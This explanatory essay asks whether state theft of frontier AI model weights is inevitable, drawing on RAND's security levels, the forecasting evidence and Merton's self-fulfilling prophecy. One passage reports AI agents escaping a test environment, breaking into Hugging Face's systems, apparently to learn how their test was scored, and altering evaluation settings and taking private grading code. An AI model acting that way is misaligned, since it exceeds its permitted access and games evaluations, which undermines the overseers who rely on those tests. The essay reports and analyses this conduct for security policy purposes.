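# Fatalism about the theft of AI model weights as an excuse for weak security

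## What does it mean to say that the theft of model weights is inevitable?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run and retrain the model on their own computers. Many frontier developers (companies that train some of the most capable AI models) therefore keep their weights secret and sell access to their models over the internet. Governments have obvious reasons to want a copy of the weights, and some people who work on AI or computer security think the most capable governments will get one whatever the developers do. Critics say this belief makes theft more likely, because developers who hold it will protect their weights less.

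Much of the argument goes wrong because people use "inevitable" for at least four different claims about theft. Only one of them is fatalism, the belief that theft will happen whatever the developer does, so effort makes no difference. Knowing what a thief gets from the weights and how capable different thieves are helps to tell the claims apart.

### What a thief gets

A model is "just a large file of numbers on a server", according to *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). A frontier model's file runs to terabytes, but a thief who copies it gets the end product of the whole training effort. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, compares reproducing a model with stealing one. To reproduce a model from scratch, a rival needs the data, the algorithms and an enormous amount of computing power; reported training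 costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure of calculations into which the numbers fit, and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent for about 750 words. A thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

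The thief also escapes supervision. A developer that serves its model over the internet can monitor what customers ask for and cut them off. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted in its work on openly released models that this monitoring becomes much harder once people hold the weights themselves. The model's own refusals offer little protection either. Many safeguards sit in the weights, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, so an adversary who has the weights could remove the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version. The usual method is fine-tuning, a short round of extra training that costs far less than the original training.

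In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the hardware to compete on price. He also expects the weights to reveal fairly little about how to build the next model. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, that knowledge is in source code, documents and engineers' heads, and some of it can leak in a brief conversation. Banerjee sees more value in stealing an unreleased model. If such a model made AI research several times faster, a country that was behind could steal it, run it in secret and catch up.

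### The attackers and the five security levels

RAND's report is also the source of the scale that most people now use when they argue about weight security. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of getting at weights. The list runs from old software that nobody has updated to bribery, tampered equipment and armed break-ins. They then sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) to match each class:

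- SL1 should stop amateurs: hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who attack everything at once and aim at nobody in particular.
- SL2 should stop most professionals in search of an easy opportunity, such as a skilled individual, or a capable group that is making only a moderate effort.
- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees belong to the same class.
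- SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, the kind that the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 times a year.
- SL5 is the level at which a developer could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Only a handful of operations get that priority.

State attackers, meaning government intelligence services and the groups they back, are thus mainly a concern at SL4 and SL5. The gap between those two levels is wide. By definition, a top-priority operation can have roughly 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years to work, a budget of up to $1 billion, and access that a state has built up over decades. State interest in AI companies has led them to begin recruiting from US intelligence, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state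 espionage*. The head of the intelligence firm Strider told reporters that spies now target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries.

RAND hedges its definitions of the security levels. A system at SL4 "can likely" stop "most" standard state operations, and the wording for SL5, the highest level, is even weaker. A developer could therefore reach SL5 and still have its weights stolen.

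The requirements also rise steeply. At SL4, RAND asks for hardware that caps how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored, and for four independent layers of defence. At SL5, it asks for eight layers, and for storage on a network with no connection to the outside world. In 2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible", by which it meant that nobody could do it with off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice. It deliberately left out measures that would need novel research, and it expected developers to need help from the national security community. By May 2026 there was a draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which draws on US government rules for secure rooms and for shielding against electromagnetic leaks. A draft standard protects nothing by itself, but it suggests that the people who wrote it think SL5 can be reached.

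### Four claims that share a word

With the scale in hand, the claims come apart:

1. State attackers will steal the weights whatever anyone does.
2. State attackers will steal the weights at present levels of effort.
3. Developers could prevent the theft, but only at a cost in speed that no competing company will pay.
4. Somebody will steal some frontier model's weights at some time.

The fatalist claim that model weights will be stolen "whatever anyone does" means that a given developer is almost certain to lose its weights over a given period, no matter how much effort it puts into protecting them. This is a very strong claim, because it covers levels of effort that no AI company has ever tried.

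Some experts do believe that theft is inevitable, at least when the attacker is in the top class. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but at the upper end their views ranged from "SL3 is enough against everyone" to the claim that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to a top-priority state operation. Fatalism is at one end of this very wide range of expert opinion, and it concerns a handful of operations a year.

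The claim about present effort fixes e at its current value and leaves the rest of the curve alone. One talk carries the claim in its title, *AI Companies Are Not on Track to Secure Model Weights*, and "not on track" is something one says to people who could still change track. Situational Awareness is harsher: on the current trajectory, Aschenbrenner writes, even North Korea could take the weights. He says this in order to demand better security. Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's report, likewise combines a bleak view of present defences with a plan for improving them, a national effort to reach the top level that he sets out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Somebody could put the chance of theft at present effort at 99% and still not be a fatalist. (Present effort is modest: security reviews place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI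 and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, though Anthropic objects that the reviewers had no access to its internal systems.)

The claim about cost concerns which value of e companies will choose. The cost is real. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, says that proper protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and letting fewer employees near sensitive information. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that such steps could slow the development of models. But "no company will pay" is a prediction about decisions, which depend on circumstances that people can change. A rule that bound every competitor would change the calculation, and so would cheaper tools. When a developer makes this prediction, unlike an outside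 analyst, it is partly announcing what it has decided to do.

The claim that somebody will steal something at some time is the easiest of the four to accept and the least informative. RAND has already counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irretrievably. But even if the claim is true, better security can still prevent most thefts, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are five developers, and each has a 10% chance of losing its weights in any given year, independently of the others. Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9^50, or more than 99%. If better protection cuts the yearly chance to 2%, at least one theft is still more likely than not, at about 64%, but the expected number of thefts falls from five to one.

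### How the claims run together in practice

Most people who sound fatalistic make more than one claim. A forum commenter called jbash, who used to work in formal security, states the strong view as clearly as anyone. Another commenter had hoped for protection good enough that a top-priority Chinese operation would probably fail to get the weights within two years. jbash thought it unreasonable to expect that for a file in regular use, and doubted that RAND's measures would achieve it. On persuading companies to adopt such security, jbash wrote, "I believe 'convince key actors' is fundamentally futile", arguing that protection that strong, "if it's possible", would more or less shut a company down and let a competitor without it take its place.

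That "if" joins two separate arguments. The first is about what security can do against the best attackers, and is close to fatalism in the strict sense. The second is about what companies will put up with, and would hold even if SL5 worked perfectly. A full reply therefore has to show both that the measures work and that companies would accept them. jbash's comment recommends more work on limiting the harm after a theft, and doesn't suggest that developers may as well neglect security.

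Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, includes the same two arguments in his definition of a "security doomer" in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025). He applies the term, half in jest, to anyone who believes that developers cannot protect AI systems "from theft by sophisticated state attackers", or at least that protection would slow research so much that it "isn't worth the effort". The first belief is fatalism, but the second is a judgement about trade-offs, which somebody could hold while believing that protection works very well.

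Brundage calls the doomer's view reasonable and agrees with much of it. Attackers need to succeed only once. No company in 2025 was more than a few months ahead of its nearest competitor, so none acting alone could accept a measure that halved its pace of research. He even expects that companies doing as much as they think they can afford will still fail to keep sophisticated states from stealing very powerful systems. Yet he rejects the conclusion because the situation could change. Hardly anyone, even among a company's own researchers, needs direct access to the weights, and the files are so large that engineers can limit how fast data travels over the cables out of a data centre. Governments and companies could share the cost of developing such defences. He is gloomy about the present but not fatalistic, and that position is hard to describe when "inevitable" is used loosely.

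### The critique in outline

Security specialists were criticizing fatalism well before anyone worried about model weights. In *A Case Against Security Nihilism* (2021), the cryptographer Matthew Green criticized colleagues who dismissed spyware from the Israeli firm NSO because they thought nobody could prevent such a well-funded attack, no matter how hard a company like Apple tried. He conceded that "at the extremes" they had a point. The security firm Bishop Fox describes how the same attitude affects daily work. People who believe everything can be hacked all the time ask "why bother patching that critical bug?" when there will only be another one next month. The firm says this happens far more often than one would think.

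Applied to weights, the complaint becomes a charge that fatalism is a self-fulfilling prophecy: a belief that is false when people first hold it, but that changes their behaviour in a way that makes it come true. The charge depends on that initial falsehood. If no effort could have stopped the thief, then slack protection did not cause the theft, and the fatalist was simply right. If effort could have made a difference, the critique runs as follows:

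1. The people who run a frontier developer come to believe that state attackers will get the weights whatever the company does.
2. Since they expect protection to achieve nothing, they spend less on it, and they refuse measures that would slow research.
3. The weights become easier to steal, for top-tier states and also for weaker attackers whom better protection would have stopped.
4. Somebody steals them. The theft looks like proof that the belief was right all along, because nobody gets to see how the same attack would have fared against the defences that the company never built.

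## How likely is it that a state will steal frontier weights?

To steal a developer's weights, a state must make a serious attempt and get past the defences. States keep their attempts secret, so nearly all the public evidence concerns the defences. That evidence supports a pessimistic forecast for the next few years, though most of it comes from targets without strong protection.

### How well developers protect their weights

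RAND's finding that nobody could yet reach SL5 dates from 2024. Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, cited RAND's suggestion that the research and development might take as long as five years in his February 2024 talk, *AI Companies Are Not on Track to Secure Model Weights*. He guessed that SL5 would cost a company about a third of its budget. He also called the problem one of the most tractable in AI safety, because it needs no new fundamental science.

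Some of that work has started. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a task force she co-leads, with about 40 people from across the industry. It aims to give US developers the option of SL5 within three years, or by about mid-2028. A draft standard followed in May 2026. The hardware is further behind. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) ranks what the field most needs, with help from more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. Its top ten items include a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, which still has to be designed, and confidential computing, which runs a model inside sealed-off hardware that hides the weights even while they are in use. Brundage wrote in 2025 that the confidential computing then on sale could not handle production-size models.

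At the top of the same list is a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, and the paper's explanation is that state attackers are more than any single company can handle alone. (Several of the authors work for Irregular, a security firm that sells some of the services the paper recommends, as the paper discloses.)

Estimates of developers' security levels have risen slowly. In early 2024, Ladish guessed that most developers were between SL2 and SL3. Fifteen months later, Thiergart thought most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, a few might be starting on SL4, and some were much further behind. The security reviews that Faisal reported in 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Developers did work on security in these years. Anthropic's security team, for example, grew from two part-timers in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024. But attackers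 also improved, and developers had more to defend.

None of these estimates comes from an audit that outsiders can check. RAND's scale also rests partly on judgement. Its scores for what each class of attacker can do are rough averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. Still, if the estimates are roughly right, the leading developers have defences suited to stopping criminals and disgruntled employees. By RAND's definitions, such defences can't be expected to stop an ordinary operation by a leading intelligence service, let alone a top-priority one.

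### What states have stolen before

Pessimists usually point to two thefts by China. In one, hackers took 22 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which held the background files of people who had applied for security clearances. Applicants have to disclose their debts, relationships and foreign contacts, so the files were ideal for blackmail. The CIA kept its own people in a different database. According to Ladish, this exposed them, because American diplomats who should have had a file but didn't were probably CIA officers, and the US had to withdraw many of them.

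In the other theft, attackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property had cost the US more than $50 billion. Many companies worked on the aircraft, and the attackers broke into some of the less secure ones and used that access to reach others.

Both owners had every reason to protect their information and failed, so a secret's value does not guarantee its protection. The thefts show how states exploit weak spots in large organisations, but not what happens when a state attacks something defended as well as anyone can defend it. The personnel office's own inspector general had criticised its security for years before the break-in, and the F-35 thieves bypassed the best-defended companies. Frontier developers are also large organisations with weak spots. They depend on many suppliers and a great deal of outside code. In May 2025, Thiergart said that weights were sometimes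 still stored on researchers' own machines, including laptops. She also mentioned an engineer who had left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design.

Iran took very serious steps to protect its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems had no connection to the internet. The US and Israel sabotaged it anyway with Stuxnet, malicious software that reportedly cost around a billion dollars to build and deliver. SL5 relies on the same sort of isolation, and Natanz suggests that isolation alone won't stop a state that cares enough. However, the saboteurs only had to get a small program in, while someone stealing weights has to get terabytes out, which gives the defenders another chance to notice or block the attack.

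### What has stayed safe

Brundage answers the pessimists with two secrets that have survived decades of interest from very capable enemies. One is the nuclear arsenal. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on a city, although there were close calls when the Soviet Union collapsed. He credits this record to billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years of work. He argues that bombs are hard to guard even though they sit idle, because planners have to be sure they will work at short notice, so the guards have had to reconcile security with use.

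That reply is only partly convincing, because a popular model answers requests all day, whereas a nuclear weapon can stay ready for 30 years without leaving its bunker. More importantly, a bomb's owner will notice when it is missing, but weights are information, which can be copied without going missing. States have protected information about nuclear weapons much less successfully than the weapons themselves. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime Manhattan Project, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

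Brundage's other example, root certificate authorities, is a closer comparison. Browsers trust these organisations by default, and check that a website is genuine by following a chain of digital signatures that ends with one of them. Each authority signs with a private key, a secret number that would let a thief impersonate almost any site. Owners routinely keep these keys safe, even though the keys are pure information, can be worth billions of dollars to a thief, and support a system that billions of people use every day.

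Certificate authorities protect their root keys partly by hardly ever using them. An authority typically keeps its root key offline and occasionally uses it to sign the certificates of lesser keys, which it then uses for daily work. Nothing can stand in for a model's weights in this way, because every answer must be calculated with the weights themselves. A key also fits on a single protected chip, whereas a frontier model is spread over many processors, often in several data centres.

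The lesser keys make a better comparison. They are in constant use, and well-run authorities keep them in hardware that produces signatures on request but never releases the key. Brundage wants a similar "deep vault" for weights, which would let questions in and answers out through narrow, well-understood channels. The idea is reasonable, since so few people need direct access to the weights. But such a vault is better at preventing theft of the secret than misuse of it. In 2011, an intruder at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar got the company's own systems to sign hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google.

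How well these precedents apply also depends on who uses the model. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is written mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research, when a model may be worth more inside the company than as a product. Such a model would be in constant use, but by far fewer people and at fewer sites, so its owner could accept isolation that would make a public service unworkable. Thiergart lists as an open question whether a model with public customers could keep answering requests at SL5 at all.

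### The record of weight thefts

No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second *International AI Safety Report* that they knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light in the year since. They warned, however, that data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers.

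The one or two leaks that RAND counted spread from copies the developers had shared outside the company, so they didn't require an intelligence service. Meta had given a language model to outside researchers before it leaked in 2023, and the French company Mistral had given one to early customers before it leaked in early 2024.

The absence of known thefts is weak evidence of safety, because a successful spy would leave the same record. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and an intelligence service has every reason to keep quiet, since a victim who learns of the theft will close the hole and may retaliate. A company that does find out may say nothing. Brundage points out that it could suffer no financial or reputational harm if the public never hears. Ladish argues that most attacks by states are never detected. His evidence is that most of the names on leaked target lists from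 the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, have never appeared in public reports of break-ins. In 2024 he expected that a state had already stolen weights or other crucial secrets from an AI company.

A little probability shows how much the silence is worth. Let p be the chance that somebody gives to a theft having happened, before considering the public record, and let q be the chance that such a theft would have become public by now. After seeing no report of a theft, that person's estimate should be

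p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

Suppose we put the probability that a state has already stolen frontier weights at 50%, before considering that no such theft has become public. If a theft had only a 10% chance of becoming public, the lack of reports lowers the estimate to about 47%. If it had a 90% chance, the estimate falls to about 9%.

If a careful intelligence service stole frontier weights, the theft probably wouldn't become public. Thefts by criminals are much more likely to come out, because criminals generally make money by demanding a ransom or selling what they took, and some like to boast. Lapsus$, a loose group made up mostly of teenagers, announced on a public channel that it had hacked the chip company Nvidia. The absence of any publicly known theft of frontier weights is therefore decent evidence that criminals haven't taken them, but almost no evidence about whether China or Russia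 has. Pessimists shouldn't treat the silence as evidence of theft either, since it is compatible with a secret theft but can't raise the probability of one. Ladish's expectation rests on what states have done to other targets.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned that six China-based AI firms had copied abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The firms used distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of the American ones. The campaigns leave little doubt that somebody in China wants the models' abilities, but distillation doesn't involve taking weights and shouldn't count as weight theft. If anything, it suggests that these six firms did not have the weights, since they would then have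 had less need to collect outputs. That evidence is weak, because an intelligence service that held stolen weights might well not share them with companies.

### Attacks are getting cheaper

All the estimates of developers' security levels assume attackers with roughly the skills that RAND described in 2024. That assumption is becoming outdated. On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest simulated company network.

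Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, so it resembles an AI developer more than most test targets do. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Testers had planted a weak route in earlier test networks for models to find, but they planted none in this one. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network without being told how.

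Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra passed the test in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. No model had completed even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

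The test had serious limits, most of which *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists. The testers had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions of the models. The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching it or responding. Some standard Windows protections were off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent security updates. The network was smaller than a real company's, with no cloud services and no real users. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, so in effect they already had a foothold inside the network.

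Other features of the test mean that the result may understate what the models can do. No human guided them, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". A state would supply human guidance and a much larger budget.

For weight theft, the most important gap in tests of AI hacking is the lack of a security team, because a thief has to stay unnoticed for long enough to move a very large file. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* has some evidence that models are improving faster at breaking in than at going unnoticed. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, the newer model's average success rose from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws and from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real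 systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Attacks that cost a few hundred dollars matter less to a state that would spend a billion on a single operation than to attackers with smaller budgets. Leading intelligence services can mount only a limited number of operations a year, partly because skilled people are scarce. Software that does the work of skilled people lets these services mount more, and lets criminals and poorer states try things that only leading services could do in 2024. If so, a developer that stays at SL3 on RAND's checklist becomes easier to steal from each year.

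The threat can also start inside the developer. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous attacker had broken into its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that the attacker was its own AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). The models had escaped from a test environment, according to *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026). METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how their test was scored. OpenAI also disclosed a separate episode on July 19, in which five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026).

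Grading code is far less sensitive than weights, and no foreign government was involved. But SL4 and SL5 depend on isolating the weights from everything else, and in July OpenAI failed to isolate test agents from its research computers. A state that gained control of such agents, or of an account that runs them, would start in a better position than most spies ever reach. In 2025 Thiergart urged developers to treat their own models as a new kind of insider threat, but the draft SL5 standard, a year later, leaves measures specific to misaligned AI for a future version.

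### What AI does for defenders

Defenders have the same tools, and so far they have used them mostly to find and fix flaws. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said in November 2026 that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the volunteers and companies behind Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports these figures and Horne's warning that attackers can now find long-tolerated flaws on the same scale. After many defenders complained that ordinary models kept refusing their security requests, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a model that refuses fewer of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

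It is unsettled whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, but British officials lean towards attackers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. At that point software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, and nobody had seen a matching rise in attacks. By November 24 the agency had seen one, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but none exploited a new kind of weakness, and most victims were organisations that had neglected basic security.

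Frontier developers ought to do better than those victims. They can use their strongest models to look for flaws in their own systems before outsiders have access to those models, and they employ people who know how to use them. This only helps if they act on what the models find, and fixing a flaw in Linux doesn't protect the weights from a bribed engineer or a tampered server.

### Likelihood by attacker and period

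Criminals and other attackers without state backing seem unlikely to steal weights from one of the leading developers in any given year. These developers' security is at or near the level designed to stop such attackers, and a successful theft by criminals would probably have become public by now. Cheap AI attacks make this judgement less certain than it was in 2024, and it doesn't apply to developers with weaker defences.

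A determined attempt by a leading intelligence service would have a good chance of succeeding against a developer near SL3, even if it were one of a hundred that the service made that year. If the attempt were a top priority for the service, it would be much more likely to succeed than fail. This will probably remain true until at least the end of 2028, because the people working hardest on SL5 were aiming only to make it available by then, and a developer would still have to adopt it.

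Whether a theft happens in that period also depends on whether a state tries hard enough, and there is little evidence about that beyond motive and past behaviour. Suppose there is a 70% chance that at least one leading state makes a top-priority attempt on at least one frontier developer by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance that such an attempt succeeds against defences like today's. The chance of theft by that route is then 56%. Both inputs are guesses, and reasonable people could move either by 20 points. The strongest forecast the evidence supports is that theft is more likely than not if protection stays about where it is. That forecast covers the leading developers as a group, so the chance for any one of them is lower. Calling theft "almost certain" would require knowledge of state plans that nobody outside the intelligence services has.

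The forecast also can't be applied to a developer that has reached SL5. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, no developer has, so nobody has seen how often a top-priority operation would succeed against one.

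## How could a belief in inevitable theft make itself true?

Whether a state steals a developer's weights depends partly on how well the developer protects them, which depends partly on what the developer's leaders think protection can achieve. A forecast of theft can therefore affect whether the theft happens. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1948) introduced the idea of a prediction that makes itself true by contrasting it with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which don't affect the comet's orbit.

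### A bank and a rumour

Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false belief come true. By "definition of the situation" he means what people believe is happening. In his example, the Last National Bank is financially sound one Wednesday morning in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it can't repay its depositors. Everyone who believes the rumour hurries to withdraw their savings before the money runs out. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, so by the end of Thursday the rumour is true. The bank is fictitious, as *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in an Oxford handbook of sociology, points out, but Merton's readers had seen hundreds of real banks fail in the 1930s.

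Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires a belief that is false at first and a change in behaviour that makes it true. If the bank had already been insolvent, the rumour would have been accurate, and if nobody had acted on it, the bank would have survived. Merton calls the result a "reign of error" because the prophet can cite what happened as proof that he was right from the beginning.

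The comparison with weights is imperfect because depositors can ruin a bank by themselves, whereas a developer's neglect leads to theft only if somebody else tries to steal the weights. So a belief in inevitable theft can raise the chance of theft but can't cause it alone. In another of Merton's examples, people in two countries think that war between them is "inevitable", so each side arms itself against the other, which helps to start the war. That case differs from weights because the harm comes from taking precautions rather than neglecting them.

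Merton's main subject was racism, and he tested one racist belief by looking at places where people had stopped acting on it. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers were strikebreakers. Merton argued that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, because thousands of people who couldn't join a union and had few other jobs open to them took work from employers whose staff were on strike. His evidence was that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where the unions had since admitted Black workers. The equivalent evidence for weights would be the record of developers that had reached SL5, but as far as outsiders know, no developer has.

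### The Idle Argument

Somebody might answer that none of this matters: if the theft is coming, it's coming. Ancient philosophers knew this reasoning as the Idle Argument. Cicero explains the name in *On Fate*, which the website Logic Museum reproduces in Latin and English: anyone who accepted the argument would never do anything. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, it runs roughly like this:

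1. If it is your fate to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you consult a doctor.
2. If it is your fate not to recover, you won't recover whether or not you consult a doctor.
3. One or the other is your fate.
4. So there is no point in consulting a doctor.

Replacing "recover" with "keep the weights" and "consult a doctor" with "pay for better security" leads to the conclusion that a developer may as well save its money.

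Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected the argument. According to Cicero, he held that fate settles some events on their own and others only in combination with the events they depend on. Laius may be fated to father Oedipus, but it makes no sense to add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman". Milo likewise cannot wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. In the same way, a patient may be fated to recover by calling the doctor. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this reply exactly right, but adds that fatalism may still cause other problems for rational deliberation.

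The prediction that "a state will steal these weights" may be true because the developer is going to neglect their security. In that case, its truth doesn't justify the neglect. The fatalist's excuse works only if the theft would happen whatever the developer did, like Socrates's death on a certain day in Chrysippus's example. That might be so for some attackers and some developers, but it depends on what defences can do against those attackers and doesn't follow from the fact that theft will happen.

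Cicero adds that another philosopher, Carneades, rejected Chrysippus's reply. Carneades argued that if earlier causes fix everything, nothing is in our power, and since something clearly is, not everything happens by fate. Someone could raise a similar worry today by granting that theft depends on neglect but claiming that competition between developers already guarantees the neglect. This is a better argument than the Idle Argument because it allows that protection works and only predicts that nobody will pay for it. An outside analyst can reasonably make that prediction, but an executive deciding what to pay can't use it as a reason not to pay, just as a patient learns nothing about medicine by predicting that he won't call the doctor.

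### A developer that gives up

Some invented numbers show what the belief does and doesn't make true. Suppose that a developer can choose between low and high effort at protecting its weights over some period, and that its leaders are fatalists:

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of theft | 90% | 40% |
| Chance of theft, as the leaders see it | 90% | 90% |

High effort costs more and seems to make theft no less likely, so the leaders choose low effort. The chance of theft is then 90%, as they expected. If ten developers reasoned like this, about nine would lose their weights, and their forecasts would score very well. With high effort, only about four of the ten would have lost their weights.

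The leaders believe that theft is 90% likely and that effort makes no difference. If the developer would otherwise have made the effort, the true likelihood was 40% until the leaders gave up, so the first belief was false and then became true, as Merton's definition requires. The second belief was false before the theft and is still false afterwards, because high effort would have cut the risk by 50 points. Fatalism therefore makes the forecast of theft true while remaining false itself, and it prevents anyone from finding out that it is false.

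How much fatalism adds to the risk of theft depends on what the developer would have done without it. Suppose competitors were so close behind that even leaders who believed in security would have made the high effort only one time in five. The chance of theft without fatalism would then have been 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 90%, or 80%, and fatalism would have added only ten points. It is therefore hard to prove that fatalism raised the risk at any real company. A critic has to show that better security would have worked, that the leaders thought it wouldn't, and that they would have paid for it if they had thought it would.

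### Why experience doesn't correct the mistake

Game theorists call the position this developer is in a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it as a situation in which each player does what is best given their beliefs about the other players, and everything that actually happens agrees with those beliefs. The players can still be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently, and the situation can last because they never see anything that contradicts them.

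A fatalist who puts little effort into security gets no evidence about whether more effort would help. Suppose an executive is 80% confident that effort is useless and theft is 90% likely regardless. The executive gives the other 20% to the true figures, which are a 90% chance of theft with low effort and 40% with high effort. A theft at low effort should leave the executive 80% confident that effort is useless, because both views made the theft equally likely. A period of high effort without a theft should lower that confidence to 40%, since that result is six times as likely if effort works (60% against 10%), and a theft despite high effort should raise it to 90%.

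A developer could take years to learn that its security had failed, because a state that stole the weights would try to hide the theft. It could learn sooner by paying friendly experts to attempt the theft. Brundage includes repeated, well-funded tests of this kind in his sketch of successful weight security.

People can correct some false beliefs by acting on them. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives the example of the old idea that permanent inflation would bring a permanent boom. A government that believes this can try it, watch it fail and give it up. But when a false belief stops people from trying a good policy, they get no new data, and the mistake is likely to persist. Fudenberg and Levine call such beliefs "superstitions".

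In the main example of a lasting superstition, an international agency has two countries that want foreign investment grant monopolies to investors. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investors put all their money into the other. The agency's statisticians see that a country without a monopoly gets nothing, while a country with one averages 3.3 units of welfare, so they recommend monopolies. If both countries refused, the investors would have no better option, and each country would get 4. The statisticians never see this because the countries never refuse at the same time.

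Developers could make the same mistake about how much strict security harms a company. Brundage worries that a company with very strict security might annoy its researchers so much that they "join a competitor down the street". If one company tried it and lost its staff, the others would conclude that strict security ruins companies. Yet the staff would have left largely because the competitor's rules were laxer, and a requirement on every developer would remove that reason to leave, at least within one country. The experience of companies that act alone therefore doesn't show how a shared rule would work.

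Fudenberg and Levine describe some ways people can correct such a mistaken belief. Patient players experiment more because they will be around to use what they learn, whereas impatient ones may never discover their mistake. Companies only a few months ahead of their rivals will find it hard to be patient. People can also work out the effects of an untried policy if they understand the situation well enough. The agency's statisticians could have predicted the investor's behaviour if they had known what it stood to gain in each case. In security, engineers can calculate how long a very large file would take to leave through a restricted connection without waiting for an attempted theft.

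Brundage makes a related point about cost: "we won't know how cheap we can make it until we try". This comes close to calling the doomer's belief self-confirming. But he argues against that belief mainly on the grounds that protection is worth developing and might become affordable, and he says much less about how the belief affects the people who hold it.

### When the forecast defeats itself

Alarm can have the opposite effect. In a footnote, Merton mentions the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true. If the developer in the example is alarmed to hear that theft is 90% likely and makes the high effort, the chance of theft falls to 40%. Its weights will probably stay safe, and people may say that the forecaster exaggerated.

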